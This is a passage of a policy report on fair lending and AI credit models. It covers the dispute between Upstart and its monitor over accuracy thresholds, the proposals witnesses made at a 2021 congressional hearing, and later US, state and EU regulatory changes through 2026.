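By the last report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart had accepted nearly everything else. It tested for proxies using the monitor's approach, adopted the 0.90 threshold and searched for alternatives whenever a group fell below it. But it refused to accept that an error within the monitor's range made a model equivalent.

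Suppose Upstart's model has an average error of 100, give or take 10, and a fairer model has an average error of 105. The monitor would accept the fairer model because 105 is well within the range of Upstart's model. Upstart instead runs both models on the same batches of data and compares their errors on each batch. If the fairer model is about 5 points worse on almost every batch, the difference is real, even if both models' errors rise and fall together from batch to batch.

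Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate. But the monitor was asking whether the difference is large enough to matter to the business, and a reliable difference of 5 points does not settle that. The monitor built a simplified model and a fairer version of it from loans made before December 2018. On loans from that period, the fairer version's error was 8.9 points worse. On loans from the first three months of 2019, it was 0.4 points worse, and the fairer version did better on two of the five batches.

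This suggests that a small advantage in development can disappear once a model is in use. The evidence is limited because it covers one quarter and the monitor had used later data to choose which variables to drop from the fairer version. The published results also don't show whether the reduction in the racial gap lasted.

Upstart said it differed from an ordinary bank because it depended on outside lenders and investors, who were highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor accepted that a court might side with the company. But a lender that insists on exactly equal accuracy will rarely adopt a fairer model, since it has already tuned its own model to be as accurate as possible. The monitor warned that elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing".

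The parties did not resolve the disagreement, and the monitoring ended in March 2024. Upstart had also proposed lower rates for disadvantaged groups, targeted by census tract, under a provision of lending law that permits such programs, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups decided they could not endorse the plan.

### Does fairness cost money?

Saleh told the task force that lenders could avoid this problem. According to the hearing transcript, he said that AI fairness tools had in many cases raised protected groups' approval rates by 10 to 30 percent "without increasing risk". In the written version, *Remarks To The Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (Saleh, 2021), he says that the tools "improved outcomes" by 10 to 30 percent, which could also mean lower prices or a smaller gap between groups.

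Neither version names a lender or explains how risk was measured. The size of the gain is also unclear. If a lender approves 30 percent of Black applicants, a relative increase of 10 to 30 percent would raise the rate to between 33 and 39 percent, while an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points would raise it to between 40 and 60 percent. Saleh also did not say what happened to white applicants' approvals, so his figures, like Girouard's, do not show how much the gap narrowed.

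Saleh conceded that when lenders search for a fairer model, most remove credit scores and run the model again, which "almost always" produces a fairer but less profitable one. Many then defend the original as a business necessity. He claimed that newer tools can keep the predictive power of a credit score while removing much of its effect on disparities. That is possible, but the monitor's results give reason to doubt that lenders can do this without losing profit. Model 2, the least discriminatory option the monitor found within its accuracy limit, would cost lenders and investors an estimated 3.6 percent of their profit.

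Trey Hollingsworth, an Indiana Republican, thought the market was already pushing lenders in the right direction, because a lender that finds creditworthy people whom others have missed makes more loans and more money. Girouard agreed. He had told members that only 45 percent of Americans have access to bank-quality credit, although 83 percent have never defaulted on a loan. The comparison exaggerates the opportunity, because someone who has never been able to borrow cannot have defaulted.

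Hollingsworth's argument is strongest when a lender turns away people who would repay, because better information then helps both lender and borrower. The argument is weaker when a lender has to choose between two models built from the same information, as Upstart did. The profits and losses may also fall on different companies. Upstart collects a fee for each loan, so the monitor expected both alternative models to raise Upstart's direct revenue, while its partners bore the cost of any extra defaults. A partner that lost money could take its capital elsewhere.

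In his questions, Foster suggested that the government might subsidize lenders to use the fairer model where fairness and profitability really conflict.

### Can lenders find fairer models reliably?

The FinRegLab and Stanford study of explanation tools, which Koide had announced, dealt with part of this question. The researchers started from federal rules on model risk management, fair lending and adverse action notices.

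They published their results in 2022 and 2023, after testing open-source tools and tools from seven companies on models of varying complexity. Some tools reliably identified the variables that mattered most to a model's decisions, even for complex models. No tool was best at every task, so a lender cannot assume that any given tool will produce accurate reasons for a refusal. Automated searches for fairer models improved fairness more, for a given loss of accuracy, than the older practice of dropping variables that contributed to the gap. This supports Saleh's view that newer methods work better than removing credit scores, but not his claim that they add no risk.

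Some researchers question whether making a model fairer has to reduce its accuracy. Relman Colfax acknowledged their work in its final report but said that, in its experience, some loss of accuracy was common. Upstart has since developed its own search for fairer models using adversarial debiasing, in which a second model analyzes the disparities in the first and provides feedback to reduce them. Upstart says this approach can lead to substantial improvement, but Relman Colfax did not verify the claim. To limit costs, Upstart planned to use the new method mainly when a group's adverse impact ratio fell below 0.80, and generally to keep using a more traditional search for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90.

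## The witnesses' proposals and what became of them

Upstart and its monitor argued over accuracy limits partly because no regulator had set any. Most of the witnesses wanted federal agencies to fill such gaps. Rice also made proposals for the people who build models and the data they use.

### What the witnesses asked of regulators

Hayes began by explaining why only some companies test their models for discrimination. Banks expect examiners to look at their models, and they have known for years that disparate impact applies to credit. Supervisors' guidance on model risk management is meant to prevent losses, but it also helps by encouraging banks to catalog their models, check that they work across populations and review them on a schedule. This leaves an audit trail for anyone testing for bias. Companies outside bank supervision face less of this pressure.

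Hayes wanted agencies to review lenders' test results routinely. Where a lender's testing was inadequate, the agency should run its own tests, including a search for less discriminatory alternatives. He also asked agencies to publish their methods, because lenders were spending money on compliance without knowing what examiners would accept, and that uncertainty might be leading some to avoid useful new data. He wanted agencies to declare discrimination illegal in markets such as checking accounts, credit reporting and debt collection. If their authority to do so was in doubt, Congress could clarify it by statute.

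When Pressley asked what Congress and regulators could do, Hayes said that outside advocates are limited in what they can do with a model, and that only an agency with supervisory powers can help a company understand how its model works.

Girouard wanted standardized tests for a different reason. Upstart could not show that its model was fair until it had made loans and seen the results. A startup could take that risk, but many large banks would not. He asked for rules or legislation that would let lenders develop and test models on a wide scale under supervision, and for more data collection across consumer lending. Gonzalez doubted that the CFPB could guide a hundred companies one at a time, as it had guided Upstart, and Girouard agreed that this would not scale. According to the hearing transcript, Girouard also complained that banks answer to at least four federal agencies as well as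 the states, and that two supervisors at the same agency may give different answers.

Girouard did not say whether lenders in a supervised trial would be immune from enforcement. If they were, his plan would closely resemble the regulatory sandboxes that consumer advocates opposed.

Saleh wanted Congress or regulators to make fairness tests mandatory and extend them to marketing, pricing and debt collection as well as loan approvals. He also wanted guidance on how much profit a lender should give up for a fairer model. In return, he wanted policymakers to ease the fear of liability among lenders that search thoroughly for fairer models.

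He was concerned that a search can create evidence against the lender. Suppose a lender finds a fairer model that would cost it little, but keeps the old one. A rejected applicant who sues can use the lender's own records to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. A lender that never searched has no such records, so the law may give lenders a reason not to search. But Saleh did not say whether a lender would have to adopt the fairer model to earn protection. Without that condition, a lender could earn protection by searching and still keep the old model.

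### Rice's proposals for developers and data

Rice (2021), in *Congressional Testimony*, wanted reviews for bias throughout a model's life cycle and thought American regulators treated discrimination as an afterthought. The regulators' recent request for information on AI had put its fair lending questions at the end, apart from topics such as explainability.

She wanted regulators, lenders, landlords and technology companies to give their staff fair housing training. As evidence that such training helps, she cited two tools for finding bias in models, Google's What-If and Microsoft's Fairlearn, which she credited to engineers trained in fairness. She also argued for diverse teams, citing Buolamwini's experience and research on innovation and profits. This evidence makes it plausible that a diverse team would catch more problems, but it doesn't measure how much less a lender's model would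 discriminate.

Rice's most original proposal dealt with the missing repayment records of declined applicants. Statisticians use methods called reject inference to estimate whether these applicants would have repaid if the lender had approved them. In one common version, the existing model assigns each declined applicant a probability of default, and the lender trains a new model on those estimates. If the old model overestimated the risk of default for renters or recent immigrants, the new one can do the same. Rice conceded that such methods are hard to justify rigorously.

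She suggested lending to a fraction of declined applicants and sharing the risk among all lenders. Suppose ten lenders each reject 300 people, and their models predict that 20 percent of them would default. A pool picks 150 of the 3,000 at random and lends each $5,000. Only 15, or 10 percent, default. Even if the pool recovers nothing from those 15, it loses $75,000, or $7,500 per lender, before counting interest from the other borrowers. The lenders can then use the repayment records to check their past rejections and train better models.

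The random choice matters because lenders would learn little about other rejected applicants if they sent only the most promising ones to the pool. A sample of 150 loans could show that 20 percent was too high an estimate, but it would be too small to show much about renters and immigrants separately. The 15 people who defaulted might end up with worse credit records than before. Rice did not specify how the pool would choose borrowers, who would run it or how lenders would divide the losses.

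Rice also wanted lenders to consider rent payments, which traditional credit scores leave out. She cited Urban Institute research in which borrowers who had not missed a housing payment in two years also paid their mortgages on time for the next three. Those borrowers had already obtained mortgages, so the finding is weaker evidence about renters whom lenders would have turned down. In August 2021, Fannie Mae announced that its underwriting software would start to consider rent payments visible in applicants' bank records.

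Rice also asked Congress to encourage federal agencies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to release more loan-level mortgage data so that outsiders could study bias. The data could include synthetic records, which imitate real ones, to protect borrowers' privacy. But she told Auchincloss that lenders should not rely heavily on synthetic data to build their models.

Koide also wanted better data. She told Gonzalez that the CFPB had not written rules under the section of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act that covers consumers' right to share their own financial data. Lenders need that data to judge applicants by their cash flow. The CFPB issued a rule in October 2024 and began reconsidering it in 2025.

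### The members' arguments about regulation

Taylor, who had spent twelve years on a bank's board, asked Girouard whether more regulation would raise Upstart's costs and so its interest rates. Girouard said it depended on the regulation, because clear rules can help companies adopt a technology. When Taylor pressed him, he granted that anything making Upstart more expensive to operate would "by definition" raise its costs. Both points can be true, because a testing standard adds a cost for every lender but may replace some of the legal advice and repeated reviews that each now pays for separately. Neither man gave figures for the added costs or the savings.

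Loudermilk was interested in a voluntary certificate for technology companies that work with banks, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had suggested in 2020. Girouard said that a community bank might need six months and hundreds of hours of meetings to vet a supplier like Upstart, and he supported letting small banks pool the work. A shared certificate could save much of that effort, but it could not fully replace testing at each bank. Two banks using the same model may have different applicants and minimum credit scores, so the gaps between groups may also differ.

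Loudermilk also wanted AI to use only "hard data" such as income and repayment history, not race or gender. That is a reasonable rule for making a lending decision, but someone checking the results for a racial gap needs to know or estimate applicants' race. Rice made this distinction in her statement and asked for such data to be used responsibly in building and testing models.

Foster suggested subsidies, which would go further than fair lending law. He wanted to use AI to promote integration between richer and poorer neighborhoods, and mentioned a program in Ottawa that used satellite images to find areas undergoing gentrification or disinvestment. Saleh answered that governments could offer "credit enhancement", covering part of lenders' losses on loans to people missing from the data. These loans would also produce new repayment records, much as Rice's pool would.

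Upstart's monitor later estimated that the fairer model it favored would reduce expected profit by 3.6 percent, the amount a subsidy would have had to replace.

### The letter to regulators

The clearest direct follow-up came on 29 November 2021, when Waters and Foster wrote to the heads of the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the CFPB, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the National Credit Union Administration. The letter, which the House Financial Services Committee (2021) published, answered the agencies' request for information about AI from that spring. Waters and Foster cited Hayes in a footnote for the point that routine reviews of models could promote inclusion and help overcome historic disparities.

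Waters and Foster asked for "comprehensive audits" of lenders' algorithms and enough expert staff to carry them out. They also wanted lenders to disclose information about their models, data and methods, and humans to review automated decisions. Their requests overlap with Hayes's request for routine testing but leave out Saleh's proposed protection for lenders that search for fairer models and Rice's proposed pool of declined applicants. Their section on racial bias repeats much of the committee staff's memorandum from before the hearing, so most of that section did not come from the witnesses.

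The two Democrats were "very concerned" about sandboxes and no-action letters, and wrote that these had "led to discrimination". Their only example was Upstart, and their footnote shows only that advocates' investigations had led the company to accept a monitor. That does not establish that Upstart discriminated or that the no-action letter caused any discrimination.

The letter could not require any agency to act, and the staff had listed no draft bill for the hearing. Later bills on the subject did not necessarily result from the hearing. For example, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have made large companies assess automated systems that make important decisions, including on loans and housing, but its sponsors had introduced an earlier version in 2019, two years before the hearing. Neither version became law.

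### Disparate impact since 2021

Federal policy moved toward Hayes's proposal for a time. In March 2022 the CFPB announced that its examiners would treat discrimination as an unfair practice in any consumer finance market, including those outside lending. Business groups sued, and in September 2023 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the agency had exceeded its authority. Hayes had anticipated doubts about that authority when he suggested that Congress could write the coverage into law, but Congress had not done so.

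In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted by the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives. That July the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact at national banks.

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act that removed the "effects test" from its regulation and stated that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It took effect on 21 July.

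Under this reading, a lender still may not use race or a proxy for it to treat applicants differently, so it must still screen for proxies. The lender no longer has a reason under the Act, though, to search for a less discriminatory alternative. Saleh had wanted to reduce liability for lenders that searched, but the CFPB's rule removes this liability for all lenders.

Courts may reject the agency's reading. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center. The center represents the plaintiffs along with lawyers from the Legal Defense Fund, one of the two groups that had negotiated Upstart's monitoring. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*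 describes the case as the second suit against the rule.

Housing law has changed less. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and an agency cannot overrule that decision. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed to delete its regulations on such claims, which define a discriminatory effect and specify what each side must prove in a lawsuit. NCSHA, an association of state housing agencies, reported that HUD thought courts should interpret the law. HUD did not assert that the claims are invalid, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). In a later notice HUD still described the change as a proposal.

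A mortgage lender can therefore still be sued for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act over a model that the CFPB would no longer question on that ground. The Act does not cover personal loans, such as those Upstart's partners made in 2021, unless they are for housing.

The CFPB's rule also affects one way to pursue Foster's goal. Lending law permits special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, but the agency has barred lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) says the ban applies to for-profit lenders. The ban would not necessarily rule out what Foster had in mind, because a subsidy for adopting a fairer model need not define borrowers by race.

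### Model risk, explanations and the review Rice wanted

Hayes wanted regulators to adapt model risk guidance to fair lending and encourage companies other than the supervised banks to follow it. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC replaced the guidance he had cited. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC said "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

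The new guidance covers conventional machine-learning models but, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes, excludes generative and agentic AI, including the large language models that researchers have been testing on mortgage applications. Regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on how examiners should review credit scoring models, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists among the rescissions. Large banks may well keep their existing controls, since a faulty model can still lose them money. But fair lending analysts can rely less on finding the audit trail that Hayes described.

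The duty to explain a refusal has lasted better. In guidance from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Lenders could not choose the closest item on a sample form if it did not reflect the real reason. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself, so it does not depend on that guidance, and the three main changes in the CFPB's 2026 rule do not concern it.

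Rice had asked Congress to have its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), review how agencies enforce fair lending law, particularly where lenders and landlords use AI. The GAO had last done such a review in 1996. In May 2025 it published a broader report on AI in financial services, which covered the technology's benefits and risks and the agencies' oversight but did not audit fair lending enforcement in detail. The GAO recommended that the credit union regulator improve its model risk guidance, and it urged Congress to let that regulator examine technology suppliers.

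Researchers have also lost access to some government data. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), Rice and nine colleagues wrote that HUD and the Justice Department had refused to share housing discrimination data for the first time since the annual report began in 1996. The withheld data are complaint records, not the mortgage data Rice asked for in 2021, but outsiders can use both to look for discrimination.

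### The states and the European Union

Some states have kept or expanded the protections that federal agencies are dropping. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over its underwriting. The state alleged that Earnest had not adequately tested its models and that its use of average loan default rates at applicants' colleges disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Pressley had raised a similar concern about education data four years earlier. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing.

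New Jersey adopted its own disparate impact rule, and in September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The same objection could apply to the searches Hayes recommended, since a lender has to look at results by race to choose the fairer model. The counterargument is that the chosen model applies the same criteria to every applicant and never considers anyone's race.

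Later that month, attorneys general from fourteen states issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing and lending, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). In 2024, Colorado had passed a broader law on automated decisions, covering both loans and housing, but legislators postponed its start in 2025.

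Rice offered Congress the European Commission's April 2021 proposal as a model. It classed credit scoring as high-risk AI, and the EU kept that classification when it adopted the AI Act in 2024, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Companies that build credit scoring systems will have to examine their training data for bias, provide for human oversight and assess whether the system meets the rules before releasing it. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is 3 percent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with the 6 percent Rice described.

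None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect that July postponed them, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, more than six years after Rice recommended the proposal to Congress.
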